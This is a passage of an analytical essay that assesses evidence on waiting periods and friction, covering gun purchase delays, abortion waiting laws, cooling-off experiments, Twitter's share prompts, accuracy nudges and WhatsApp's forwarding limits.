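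Hadah and colleagues also looked for a dose-response relationship, since longer waits should prevent more deaths if delay is what matters. Each extra day was associated with 0.063 fewer firearm suicides per 100,000, a fall of 0.74%. This is weak evidence because the result is significant only at the loosest conventional level. It is also inconsistent with the main estimate, because at that rate a seven-day wait would prevent 0.44 deaths per 100,000, less than half the main estimate of 0.92.

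The figures for particular groups are harder to believe. The table gives deaths per 100,000 people in each group. Its last column extrapolates by assuming, as the researchers' model does, that each extra day has the same effect.

| Group | Average firearm suicide rate | Estimated fall from having a wait | Estimated fall per extra day | Wait at which the rate would reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
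| Everyone | 8.45 | 0.92 | 0.063 | 134 days |
| Men | 14.86 | 1.5 | 0.096 | 155 days |
| White people | 16.11 | 14.4 | 4.12 | 4 days |
| People aged 55 and over | 24.99 | 25 | 5.63 | 4 to 5 days |

If the figures for white people were right, a four-day wait would end firearm suicide among them, which has not happened in any state with a longer wait. The figures also don't fit the overall result. In a county that is 80% white, a fall of 14.4 per 100,000 among white people would lower the total rate by 11.5, about twelve times the fall that the study reports for everyone. For both results to be right, deaths among other groups would have had to rise enormously.

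Small counties may be the cause. In a county with 200 older residents, a single death produces a rate of 500 per 100,000, and the rates for people over 55 vary widely from county to county. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* that suicide is rare enough for policy studies to lack statistical power, especially when they compare demographic groups. Hadah and colleagues urge caution about the size of their estimates, and the result for people over 55 could well be due to chance (p = 0.18).

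Repeals provide another test. If waiting periods prevent firearm suicides, those deaths should rise when a state drops its wait, and suicides by other methods should stay level or fall as some people switch to guns. In the eight states that repealed a wait, firearm suicides rose by 4.5%, as expected. But suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, and repealing a rule about guns is very unlikely to have caused that. Something else probably increased suicides in these states, and it may also explain the rise in firearm suicides.

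The study adds some support for an effect, because several different statistical methods all showed a fall in firearm suicides. But its 12% estimate is probably too high. The researchers acknowledge that states often pass gun laws in bundles, so other measures adopted at the same time may have caused some of the fall. Their headline figure of about 3,000 lives saved a year assumes that everyone in the country lives under a waiting period, because a fall of 0.92 per 100,000 comes to about 3,000 deaths only across the whole American population.

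### Wisconsin's repeal and the overall rating

In June 2015 Wisconsin abolished its 48-hour wait for handguns. Studying a single state avoids mixing laws from different decades, but it requires a good comparison. The usual method, synthetic control, builds one from a weighted average of other states, with weights chosen to best match Wisconsin's past. If the average tracked Wisconsin closely until 2015 and the two then diverged, the gap between them is the estimated effect of the repeal.

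Wisconsin is a bad fit for this method. In 73 of the 161 months before the repeal, its handgun suicide rate was higher than that of any of the eight comparison states, so no blend of their rates could match it. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, gets around this by building a blend for every state. If Wisconsin makes up part of the blend for Iowa, a jump in Wisconsin's suicides after 2015 will lift the blend above Iowa's actual rate, and the size of the jump can be calculated from that gap.

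This method puts the rise in handgun suicides after the repeal at about 30%, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The direction agrees with the other suicide studies, but the size is doubtful. Wisconsin's own comparison carries only about 10% of the weight in the estimate, while Iowa and Indiana together carry 70% and show much smaller effects. Indiana and Mississippi together carry more than half, although neither is on the paper's list of eight comparison states. Powell's main purpose was to introduce the method, and he used Wisconsin to demonstrate it. One state's experience would be weak evidence even if the estimate were more reliable.

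Other recent estimates fall between these extremes. Arnold and Priestley (2025), whose paper is described in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall, with weaker effects near the borders of states that have no wait. Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) gives a figure of 13% from another study. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together, which reduces the risk of crediting one law with another's effect. The effects of single laws were generally small and very uncertain, but moving from the most permissive set of laws to the most restrictive was associated with about 20% fewer firearm deaths.

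The American research organisation RAND has spent a decade weighing this evidence. The fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, released in January 2026, draws on 207 studies of 18 kinds of gun policy (RAND, 2026). Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that the reviewers found moderate evidence linking waiting periods to fewer firearm suicides and fewer total homicides, and limited evidence linking them to fewer total suicides and fewer firearm homicides. Moderate is one step below RAND's highest rating, which it gives to laws on storing guns safely away from children.

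The evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides is rated higher than the evidence that they reduce gun homicides, which looks odd because a wait for guns could reduce the total only by reducing gun homicides. But the ratings measure how many good studies point the same way on each outcome, not the size of the effect, and different studies measure different outcomes. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) had already reported moderate evidence on firearm suicides and total homicides, so the rating for either has not changed after six more years of research.

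A cautious reading is that waiting periods prevent a small share of firearm suicides, probably nearer 5% than 12%, and may prevent some homicides.

### Is it the time or the second trip?

A gun waiting period could stop a purchase because the customer has to wait or because they have to drive back to the shop. Even a perfect count of deaths would not be enough to separate these two effects.

Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, studied a six-month nationwide surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases than in states where buyers could take a handgun home at once. Homicide rates were also 3% lower in the states with delays. The researchers argue that fully rational buyers would not behave like this. If a gun is worth having for twenty years, it should still be worth having after a wait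 of a few days. So some of the people who didn't buy had probably been acting on impulse, though we can't tell from sales figures whether they changed their minds during the wait, left when they heard about it, or never found the time to go back.

American abortion laws come closer to separating the effect of waiting from the effect of inconvenience. Many states have required patients to receive counselling and then wait, commonly for 24 hours or more, before an abortion. Supporters have said that this allows time for reflection, while opponents have said that it burdens patients. Some states allow counselling by telephone, post or internet, so patients need only one clinic visit, while others require it in person, which means two visits. If time for reflection changes decisions, both kinds of law should reduce the number of abortions, but if the reduction comes from the burden of an extra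 visit, only the two-visit laws should have this effect.

*Cooling off or Burdened?* (2021), by the economist Caitlin Myers, compared abortion waiting periods that required two trips with those that required only one. Under two-trip laws, abortions among a state's residents fell by about 9% and births rose by about 1.5%. More of the remaining abortions took place in the second trimester, which suggests that many patients still had abortions, but later than they otherwise would have. One-trip laws had little detectable effect.

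This is the best evidence available that a short wait does not, by itself, change many considered decisions. Patients have usually had days or weeks to think before they contact a clinic, so another day adds little. A second trip, however, may mean another day off work, another long drive and another day of childcare, which is hardest on people who live far away or have little money.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of travel, because a second appointment also takes time to arrange. A patient in a two-trip state may wait a week where the law requires a day, so part of the effect could come from the longer delay. A conversation in person might also persuade some people whom a telephone call would not. But under either explanation, the legal minimum wait did not make the difference. While the figures help explain how the laws reduced abortions, whether that reduction is a benefit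 or a harm is a moral question.

### Delay with nothing else attached

In a laboratory, researchers can impose a wait with almost no downside. The standard test is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Many people reject low offers, such as €1 out of €10, even though they would be better off accepting. Anger at the unfairness seems to be one reason.

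Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel tested whether the anger fades in *Let me sleep on it* (2011). Players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they had to answer at once, and between 60% and 80% when the researchers delayed the decision by about ten minutes. Nobody had to travel or fill in an application, so the change must have come from the players themselves. Loewenstein's theory predicts this effect.

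A longer wait did not reliably have a larger effect. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz report a large internet experiment with a 24-hour cooling-off period. Some participants bargained over cash, and others over tickets in a lottery with large prizes, used to represent high stakes. The wait reduced rejections of offers in the lottery group. In the cash group, rejections were more common to begin with and stayed common after the wait.

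One explanation is that refusing a small sum costs little, so a player who rejects unfair offers on principle will still reject them the next day. Refusing a large prize may look foolish once the anger has gone. On this view, waiting changed only the answers that people would not defend later. This is a guess about motives, and the experiments do not show that accepting an unfair offer is wiser. It is also unclear why ten minutes had a strong effect in one laboratory when a whole day had none on the cash players online.

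### Which choices a wait changes

The bargaining and abortion results are compatible because a wait does not affect every choice in the same way. A player who receives an insulting offer reacts within seconds, so waiting ten minutes can change the decision. A patient who books an appointment has already had time to reflect, so waiting another day has little effect.

Most gun buyers probably want a gun for reasons that will still hold next week, so the wait is a nuisance to them. A few are in a crisis, and a delay of a few days may be enough to prevent a suicide even if nothing about their lives has improved. The small size of this second group would explain why careful studies find that waiting periods reduce suicides by a few per cent instead of a third or a half. Even an effect this small can fit the case for asymmetric paternalism, because the error that the rule prevents is permanent.

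A second trip deters the people who find it hardest to make, whether or not they are undecided. A rule that relies on burden can therefore reduce the number of purchases or procedures much more than one that relies on reflection, while doing less to improve anyone's decision. When a rule combines a wait with an extra step, a regulator can find out which matters by keeping the wait and removing the step, as the one-trip laws effectively did. If the drop disappears, reflection did not cause it.

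## Prompts that ask people to think before they post

A share prompt is a message that appears just before someone posts or shares something, and the person can dismiss it with a tap. It takes a few seconds, while waiting periods last for days and some rules also require a second trip. Most strong feelings last longer than a few seconds, so a prompt that changes what people do probably works by changing what they pay attention to.

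People can easily share things without paying much attention, because sharing takes one or two taps on most social networks and many users do it several times a day out of habit. A share prompt pauses the share and shows the user one question, such as whether they have read the article. The user can then go ahead, change the post or drop it.

A prompt can reduce the spread of false news either by making people share less of everything or by making them choose better. Suppose the users of a network share 100 articles a day, of which 80 are accurate and 20 are false. If a prompt stops them from sharing one article in five at random, they share 64 accurate articles and 16 false ones, so false news still makes up a fifth of what people see. If the prompt instead makes them drop only four false articles, they also share 16 false ones but keep sharing all 80 accurate ones.

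Any nuisance can reduce sharing, so researchers compare a prompt's effects on true and false items to find out whether people are choosing better. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) uses a measure called sharing discernment, which is people's willingness to share true news minus their willingness to share false news. Discernment stays the same if a prompt reduces both by the same amount.

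### Asking people to open the article

In June 2020 Twitter, now called X, began asking some users to open a link before retweeting it to their followers. *Read before you RT* (Wagner, 2020) reports that the company hoped to discourage misinformation and encourage more thoughtful conversation. That September, Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33% (Neowin, 2020). It also said that some people decided not to retweet after opening the article.

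These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many people opened articles before. If only 10 in 100 did, a 40% rise would bring the number to 14, and the other 86 would still be retweeting articles they had not opened. Twitter also did not report how many people changed their minds. Opening an article is at least a step towards an informed choice, but some people open one without reading it, and others read a false story and believe it. The figures therefore show that the prompt changed a habit, but not whether people shared less or chose better.

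### A second look at an angry reply

Twitter ran a much better test on offensive replies. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial with 219,052 users. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time and the company funded the research, but they assigned users to the two groups at random, so the comparison is fair.

When a user tried to send a reply, an algorithm estimated how likely it was to contain threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. If the estimate was high enough, half of the users saw a panel that showed them the reply and let them send, edit or delete it. The other half never saw the panel. Human reviewers agreed that 95% of a sample of the replies the algorithm picked out were toxic. No user saw the panel more than twice in a day.

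Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were just as offensive and three were worse. Some users had only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks. About 8% of all prompted replies therefore became milder, so the prompt improved or stopped roughly one reply in six.

Over the whole trial, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The fall is smaller than one in six, probably because most offensive replies didn't trigger a prompt. Users in the unprompted group wrote about two replies each that qualified for one, a third of the offensive replies they sent. Improving a sixth of those would reduce the total by between 5% and 6%, close to what the trial found.

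Users in both groups sent about 200 replies in all, with no significant difference between them. Katsaros and colleagues take this as evidence that a prompt can reduce abuse without reducing participation, and that seems right for participation in general. But the total cannot show whether people replaced the offensive replies they gave up with civil ones, because a change of 0.4 replies would be too small to detect within the normal variation around 200.

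Some of the effect extended beyond the prompted replies. In the prompted group, 12.9% fewer people than in the other group went on to write five or more replies that qualified for a prompt. (The paper's discussion gives 20%, but its counts of 8,232 and 9,450 people give 12.9%.) Prompted users also received slightly less abuse, which may have left them with fewer quarrels to continue. About 2.9% of the responses to their prompted replies were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the other group.

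The researchers designed the panel for people in a "hot state", the passing feeling Loewenstein's theory describes. They predicted that users who had a chance to reconsider would later delete fewer tweets out of regret, but users in both groups deleted about 18 tweets each. Deletion is a rough measure of regret, because people delete tweets for many reasons and the panel affected only a few of each user's tweets. Still, although the panel changed behaviour, the trial does not show that it did so by letting anger cool.

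### Reminders about accuracy

When asked, most people say they want to share only accurate news, and many can tell true headlines from false ones. Yet what they choose to share depends little on what they think is accurate. Pennycook and Rand argue that this is partly because people scrolling through a feed are thinking about other things, such as what their friends will find funny. An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about whether news is true. In the most common version, participants rate the accuracy of one neutral headline before they decide which other headlines they would share. This reminder therefore comes earlier than an ordinary share prompt and does not block any particular post.

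Pennycook and Rand combined all 20 experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The table shows the average willingness to share on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | No prompt | After a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| Discernment (true minus false) | 0.055 | 0.095 |

Willingness to share false headlines fell by about 10%, while the small rise for true headlines could be due to chance. The drop was therefore specific to false headlines. The researchers also report the same change as a 72% improvement in discernment. That percentage is much larger because discernment was so low to begin with.

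Other researchers have questioned whether the prompts work on conservatives and whether their effect fades quickly. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, which summarises the same experiments, the prompts were less effective among Republicans in samples from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. That difference did not hold up in more representative samples. Pennycook and Rand also found no significant fading as participants worked through the headlines, though such experiments last only minutes. They included their unpublished studies, so they did not leave out failures. However, participants only said what they would share, and they knew they were in a study.

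Researchers also disagree about why these prompts work. In an experiment on Twitter, Guriev and Henry compared several ways of reducing the spread of false news, including fact-checks and an extra click to confirm. Reminding people about false news worked best, because it reduced the sharing of false items and increased the sharing of true ones. In their model, the reminder worked mainly by making people more conscious of how sharing something false would affect their reputation, and almost not at all by changing what they believed to be true. The model treats the nuisance of each extra step as a separate influence on sharing, and the reminder added very little nuisance.

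An accuracy prompt can also require more effort. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) describes experiments in which participants had to explain why a headline was true or false. They were less likely to share false information than people who did not have to explain.

### What happened outside the laboratory

Users of a real social network can scroll past a reminder, so the effect should be smaller there. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two large trials that delivered the reminders as ads.

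A team at Meta ran one trial with 33 million Facebook users. Over three weeks, those in the treatment group saw about three accuracy advertisements in place of ordinary ones. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first advertisement reduced the chance of sharing any more within an hour by 2.6%. It had no significant effect on how many other posts people shared. The researchers found no effect on misinformation over the full three weeks.

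Academic researchers ran the other trial on Twitter, using advertisements to show people about three reminders a day for at least eight days. Users who had recently shared low-quality content shared 3.7% less of it than similar users who were not in the campaign. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw any of the advertisements. If the whole effect came from those people, the average reduction among them was roughly 6% (3.7 ÷ 0.6).

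These effects are much smaller than the 10% from the survey experiments, though they are similar to what advertising usually achieves. They also depend on who is in the sample. Another Twitter experiment, on people who had not recently shared low-quality content, found no effect. The average across all the Twitter experiments was a fall of about 1%, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers reasonably reply that a reminder cannot stop people from sharing misinformation if they were not going to share any.

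The evidence for better choices is also mixed. On Twitter, the number of other posts stayed about the same, which suggests that people became more selective. But the proportion of their tweets that was low-quality, which is the more direct measure of selectiveness, did not change significantly.

Another pair of trials gives a reason to be careful with effects this small. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports on advertising campaigns aimed at 967,640 Twitter users, some of whom saw a video that warned about emotional manipulation. The video made no meaningful difference to what people shared. Its message differed from an accuracy prompt, and Twitter's imprecise ad targeting may have hidden an effect. The choice of time window raises a more general concern, because the researchers could get different and sometimes opposite significant results by measuring over one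 hour, six hours or a day. The Facebook trial had a far larger sample, but its main result also comes from a single hour.

### When Twitter steered people towards quoting

In October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button for everyone. Until then, users could share a tweet as it was or choose to quote it with a comment. After the change, tapping the button opened a comment box, which users could leave empty to make an ordinary retweet. The company hoped that thinking about what to say would also make people consider whether the tweet was worth sharing.

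In an account of its election measures, Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quotes rose by 26%, and that the two together fell by 20%. The rise in quotes did little to offset the fall in retweets because quotes had been rare. Twitter's percentages imply that out of every 100 shares before the change, about 94 were retweets and 6 were quotes. Afterwards there were about 72 retweets and between 7 and 8 quotes.

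The additional quotes contained little thought. Of these, 45% were a single word, and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. If the benefits manager's AI assistant asked for a reason before it removed the caseworkers' sign-off, she could likewise satisfy the request by typing "backlog" without reflecting.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion. In *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023) followed 82,617 American users before, during and after the change. The average comment shrank slightly, from 71 characters to 67, and a smaller share of comments gave reasons or showed respect for other views. These declines were smaller among people who already quoted often, and the researchers conclude that the change made those users more thoughtful. By their estimates, however, only people whose tweets were already about two-thirds quotes would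 have given reasons more often than before.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the time between a tweet being posted and being quoted, which averaged about eight days, rose by roughly four hours. This doesn't show that people thought for longer before quoting, because that time mostly depends on how old a tweet was when someone came across it.

Twitter withdrew the change on 16 December 2020. In November it had said that the change slowed misleading information by reducing sharing by 20%. In the December announcement, reproduced in iPhone Mania (2020), the company said that it did not believe people had become more thoughtful, and gave this and the overall fall in sharing as its reasons for ending the experiment. Social networks depend on people sharing things, so a company also has a commercial reason to drop a prompt that reduces sharing, especially if its rivals have nothing similar.

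Some of the fall in sharing may have come from confusion rather than from users reconsidering the tweet. Notícias ao Minuto (2020) reports that some users did not realise they could still retweet without a comment.

*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) tested whether the change mainly reduced sharing of unreliable news, which could still have made a 20% fall in sharing worthwhile. Across more than 160,000 tweets by American news organisations, retweets fell by over 15% on average. The fall was no larger for organisations that independent raters considered unreliable, and if anything it was slightly smaller, so the change did not help people to separate reliable news from unreliable news.

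Twitter's prompt reduced retweets of left-wing news organisations by about 20% but of right-wing ones by only 5%, a difference Twitter had not intended. Ershov and Morales considered other explanations, such as automated accounts and the tone of the tweets, and concluded that conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. The change also had less effect on tweets by college football teams from mostly Republican counties. Visits from Twitter to news websites fell too, most of all for liberal organisations. A prompt shown to everyone can thus have an uneven effect, because it slows only the people who pay attention to it.

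The study is limited because it compares tweets before and after the change, with no randomly chosen group that kept the old button, and the weeks before an election are unusual. It also rates whole organisations instead of individual stories, so its figures would not show whether users had become better at spotting the occasional false story from a reliable newspaper. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with any large improvement in people's choices.

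### Which part of the pause does the work

Most prompts shown before people share a post combine a message, a short wait and an easy way to back out, so researchers cannot tell from the results which part matters. When Grüning and colleagues tested the parts of the phone app *one sec* separately, the button for backing out worked best, the wait helped less and the message did not work.

Their six-week field study of 280 people also shows that a pause can reduce app use before it appears. By the last week, people tried to open their target apps about 37% less often than in the first, according to My Teens World, a website that summarises research for parents. That leaves about 63 attempts for every 100 in the first week. If people closed the app at the pop-up on 36% of those attempts, the study's average, about 40 openings remained, a drop close to the 57% that the study reports. Most of the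 reduction therefore came from people making fewer attempts.

Riedel is the app's developer, as Time notes, which is one reason to be careful with these figures. Another is that people who have just installed an app to cut their phone use may be trying to cut it in other ways too. The figures also count only attempts and openings. These users wanted to use the restricted apps less, since they had chosen them themselves, but on a social network less sharing is not necessarily better, because the posts people drop may be the accurate ones.

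The finding about the message seems to conflict with the research on accuracy prompts, which are little more than a message. People who install *one sec* may already know that they want to use their phones less, in which case the message adds nothing, but an accuracy prompt may raise a question that people were not considering. This would also explain why the empty comment box on Twitter achieved so little, since it interrupted people without asking them anything in particular. No experiment has compared all these designs on the same people, so this explanation is a guess.

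The delete button on Twitter's panel for offensive replies may have had more effect than the request to reconsider, if the option to back out matters as much for posts as it does for apps. Katsaros and colleagues tested only one version of the panel, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

### How long the effect lasts

Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw Twitter's panel, and a smaller share each time after that. This suggests habituation, though the researchers point out that some people may have learned to hold back before writing, leaving fewer replies that trigger the panel. They recommend changing the wording and design from time to time. The Twitter trial of accuracy reminders did this by rotating 50 videos, and its effect showed no sign of fading during campaigns of 8 to 22 days.

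Effects can also disappear when reminders are rare. When people on Facebook saw about one advertisement a week, the reduction in misinformation was detectable in the hour after the first advertisement but not over three weeks. *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, a study of phone use, tested mild, easily reversible changes to iPhone settings, and people's old habits began to return after a few days.

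Twitter's change to the retweet button had a small lasting effect. In January 2021, after the ordinary button had returned, the users Zhang and colleagues tracked were still quoting tweets more than they had before the change. But there is little sign that the change made them reflect more, as Twitter had hoped it would.

Several other platforms adopted prompts like the one for offensive replies. In 2021, Katsaros and colleagues listed Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok, and noted that none had published detailed results. Companies can remove such prompts as easily as they add them, and outside researchers can seldom run a randomised test without the companies' help. WhatsApp's limit on how many chats a message can be sent to at once, and others like it, are less likely to lose their effect as users get used to them, because they work whether or not the user stops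 to think.

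## Limits on forwarding messages

Unlike a share prompt, a forwarding limit slows even people who pay no attention to it. Under a cap of five chats, someone who forwards a rumour without thinking reaches only five chats at a time. They can forward it again to five more, so the limit adds friction without blocking anything, as MIT Technology Review points out. Reaching 20 chats takes four rounds of choosing names instead of one.

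### From 256 recipients to one chat

Until July 2018, WhatsApp users could forward a message to as many as 256 people at once, and the app did not label forwarded messages for recipients. Meyer (2019) reports in *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages* that rumours about child abductors spread through the app in India and led to mob lynchings. India was WhatsApp's biggest market, with 200 million of its 1.5 billion users (Fortune, 2018).

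That month WhatsApp began testing a forwarding limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, where it also removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos. In its announcement, *More changes to forwarding* (2018), the company presented the limits as a way to keep the app private and personal and did not mention the killings. In January 2019, after six months of testing, WhatsApp made five chats the limit everywhere.

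In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WhatsApp added a much tighter limit for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards, allowing users to send them to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp can apply this limit without reading the messages, which are encrypted so that only the people in a chat can read them. According to WABetaInfo, each message carries a hidden counter, and the app only has to check the number.

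WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* describes an intermediate limit that WhatsApp tested in 2022, which lets users send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time. Guiding Tech's *Why Can’t I Forward Messages on WhatsApp* gives the resulting limit as five chats, only one of which can be a group.

### How a cap can end a chain

A simple model shows why the exact number matters. Suppose everyone who forwards a message sends it to k chats, and each of those chats leads to a new forward with probability p. Each forward then produces, on average,

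R = k × p

more forwards. The message spreads further with each round if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

If p is 0.1, a cap of 20 gives R = 2, so one forward leads on average to two more, then four, then eight, reaching 1,024 at the tenth doubling. Lowering the cap to five gives R = 0.5, so the number of new forwards halves on average at each step, and the whole chain averages two forwards (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

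The table gives R for messages that people are more or less eager to pass on.

| Cap | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 chats | 5.1 | 25.6 | 76.8 |
| 20 chats | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 chats | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 chat | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A cap of five greatly slows a message with p above 0.2 but cannot stop it. At p = 0.3, a message passes 1,000 forwards per round after four rounds under a cap of 20, and after 18 rounds under a cap of five.

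The one-chat limit deals with messages like this. Suppose the cap is five chats for the first five rounds and one chat after that. The number of forwards per round climbs from one to about five, reaches almost eight in the sixth round, then falls to about two and continues toward zero. The chain ends after roughly 24 forwards, whereas it would grow indefinitely with only a cap of five.

This calculation can fail with real users in several ways. A person who forwards the same message four times reaches 20 chats, which puts R back at 2. Large groups are a bigger problem, because several members may each pass a message on. If one member in 100 forwards a message posted to a group of 200, that chat produces two new forwards, and the number of forwards doubles every round even under a cap of one.

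Users can reset the forwarding count by pasting the text into a new message, or by saving a photo and sending it as their own. Poynter (2018) reported, in the week WhatsApp announced its first limits, that fact-checkers in Brazil had already seen people do this with images and videos to remove the "forwarded" label.

The model also assumes that everyone uses their full allowance. Many people forward a joke to only one friend, so a cap of five makes no difference to them.

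### The company's own figures

WhatsApp says that forwards fell by 25% worldwide after its earlier limits. Within about two weeks of introducing the one-chat limit, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

The cap could have produced the second figure without changing anyone's decision to forward. If people had been sending each of these messages to an average of 3.3 chats and could now send it to only one, the number sent would fall by 70% even if just as many people chose to forward. A cap is meant to reduce forwarding in this way, but the reduction is not evidence that people reflected before they forwarded.

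WhatsApp's figure may also overstate the effect of the one-chat limit. The company introduced the limit after forwarding surged early in the pandemic, and some of that surge might have passed anyway. WhatsApp did not report results for a comparison group without the limit. Copies that restarted the forwarding counter would also have dropped out of the count while still circulating.

Neither percentage shows that people received less false information. Encryption hides the content of forwarded messages, and WhatsApp acknowledged that people also forward useful advice, funny videos and prayers. The limit may have reduced true and false messages equally.

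Outsiders could not check the counts either. Researchers who study private chats depend on users to donate them, and few do. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) used chats donated by 31 people in India, all Hindu men aged 21 to 34, and by 74 people in Indonesia and 75 in Colombia. Samples like these can show what kinds of messages go viral but are far too small to test a claim about worldwide totals.

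### Slowed or stopped?

Public groups are easier to study because anyone with an invitation link can join. Melo, Vieira and colleagues used them for the first independent test of the limits, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They collected posts from about 6,500 political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around each country's election. They tracked 784,000 different images, since images usually pass from group to group unaltered, and mapped the network by linking any two groups that shared a member.

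The researchers then simulated a rumour on this network, using a model from the study of epidemics. One randomly chosen user posts a message to a limited number of groups. Everyone in those groups sees it and has some chance of passing it on under the same limit. They compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups.

The limit of five slowed a message's spread by a factor of ten or more, and by up to a hundred compared with the original limit of 256, but did not reliably stop it. A message that people were very willing to share could still reach the whole connected network quickly.

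In the simple model above, a message with p = 0.1 dies out under a cap of five. Melo and colleagues also set their sharing probabilities at 0.1 in several simulations, but the message spread widely. Groups explain much of the difference. If a post reaches a group of 100 people and each has a one-in-ten chance of sharing it, the post produces ten new senders on average.

In the basic version of the simulation, users never lost interest in a message, so a limit could do little except delay its spread. The researchers therefore ran another version in which each message lasted a limited number of rounds. Under a cap of five, messages that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, and those that lasted 150 rounds usually reached nearly everyone. Shorter-lived messages did not spread as far.

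A delay can therefore be enough if people lose interest before the message arrives. About 80% of the real images disappeared from the groups within two days. The researchers used the actual gaps between posts to convert rounds into minutes. They estimated that in India a message could reach 60% of users in the first 200 minutes, while in Indonesia it would take more than two weeks to reach over 80%. On those estimates, people would lose interest in most Indonesian rumours before they spread widely, but many Indian rumours would spread first. The Indian groups also contained more automated, spam-like posting, which a limit designed for people forwarding by hand may do little to slow.

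These results probably make the limits look weaker than they are for ordinary users. Political groups attract activists who want to spread their side's messages, whereas most WhatsApp conversations are private. The study also came out before the one-chat limit. Still, the groups matter because their members carry messages into private chats. Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, told Poynter (2019) that the team had not expected the groups to be so closely connected. Poynter also reports that after Brazil's education minister claimed in 2019 that university campuses were full of naked people, circulation of old and misleading pictures of nude students rose by 950% within a day, although the five-chat limit was already in force.

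### Ways around the limits

In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) studied real forwards instead of simulated ones. They analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups and concluded that users could easily get round the restrictions. Among duplicates of photos and videos that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times, 59% did not carry the mark and so were not subject to the one-chat limit.

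Some of those copies probably came from people who saved the file and sent it as a new message. Others may have been forwarded fewer than five times, without anyone evading the limit. The limit applies to each chain of forwards, not to the picture itself, so a popular picture can spread along many chains at once.

It is much less clear whether the limits drove anyone to another app. WhatsApp's percentages cover only its own service, and the studies of public groups did not track users on other apps. Users could have switched to Messenger, which had the same owner and no comparable limit until September 2020, when Facebook announced a cap of five people or groups in *Messenger Launches Forwarding Limits*. Tantuco reports that when the cap reached the Philippines that December, users saw a warning after five recipients and could continue once they had acknowledged it. That makes it closer to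 a share prompt than to WhatsApp's limit.

Most evasion of the limit probably took place inside WhatsApp, where a sender could copy and paste a message to the same people in a few seconds. Moving to another app would have been awkward, because the sender's friends and groups would have had to move too.

### The tightest limit for the fewest messages

WhatsApp's limits become stricter as a message travels further. Users can forward a new message to five chats at once, but they can forward one that has already passed through five forwards to only one chat at a time. Few messages get that far. In chats donated by users in India and Brazil, *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) found that the vast majority of messages were not forwards and only about 1% carried the "forwarded many times" mark. That share might have been higher without the limits, but it suggests that the strictest rule rarely affects everyday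 conversation.

WhatsApp applies the one-chat limit only after a message has passed through five forwards, which burdens users much less than applying it to every message would. A universal limit would have annoyed anyone sending a holiday photo to both sides of the family and gained little, since most such photos go no further. After five forwards, people have shown that they are willing to keep passing a message on, so WhatsApp can count forwards instead of predicting which messages will spread.

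Another possible reason to restrict messages that have been forwarded many times is that they are less likely to be accurate. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, model people who hear a claim through a chain of others, any of whom may garble it or change it on purpose. Suppose each retelling has a 10% chance of turning a true claim into a false one, or the reverse. A claim that starts out true has a 90% chance of being true after one retelling, but only 66% after five and 55% after ten.

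Jackson and colleagues conclude that a platform can improve the overall accuracy of what people hear, without checking any of it, by limiting how many times a message can be relayed. If the platform cannot count relays, limiting the number of recipients also helps, because a larger share of what people hear then comes from nearby. For example, if each person hears from five others, 81% of the sources within three steps of a listener are exactly three steps away, compared with 57% if each person hears from two.

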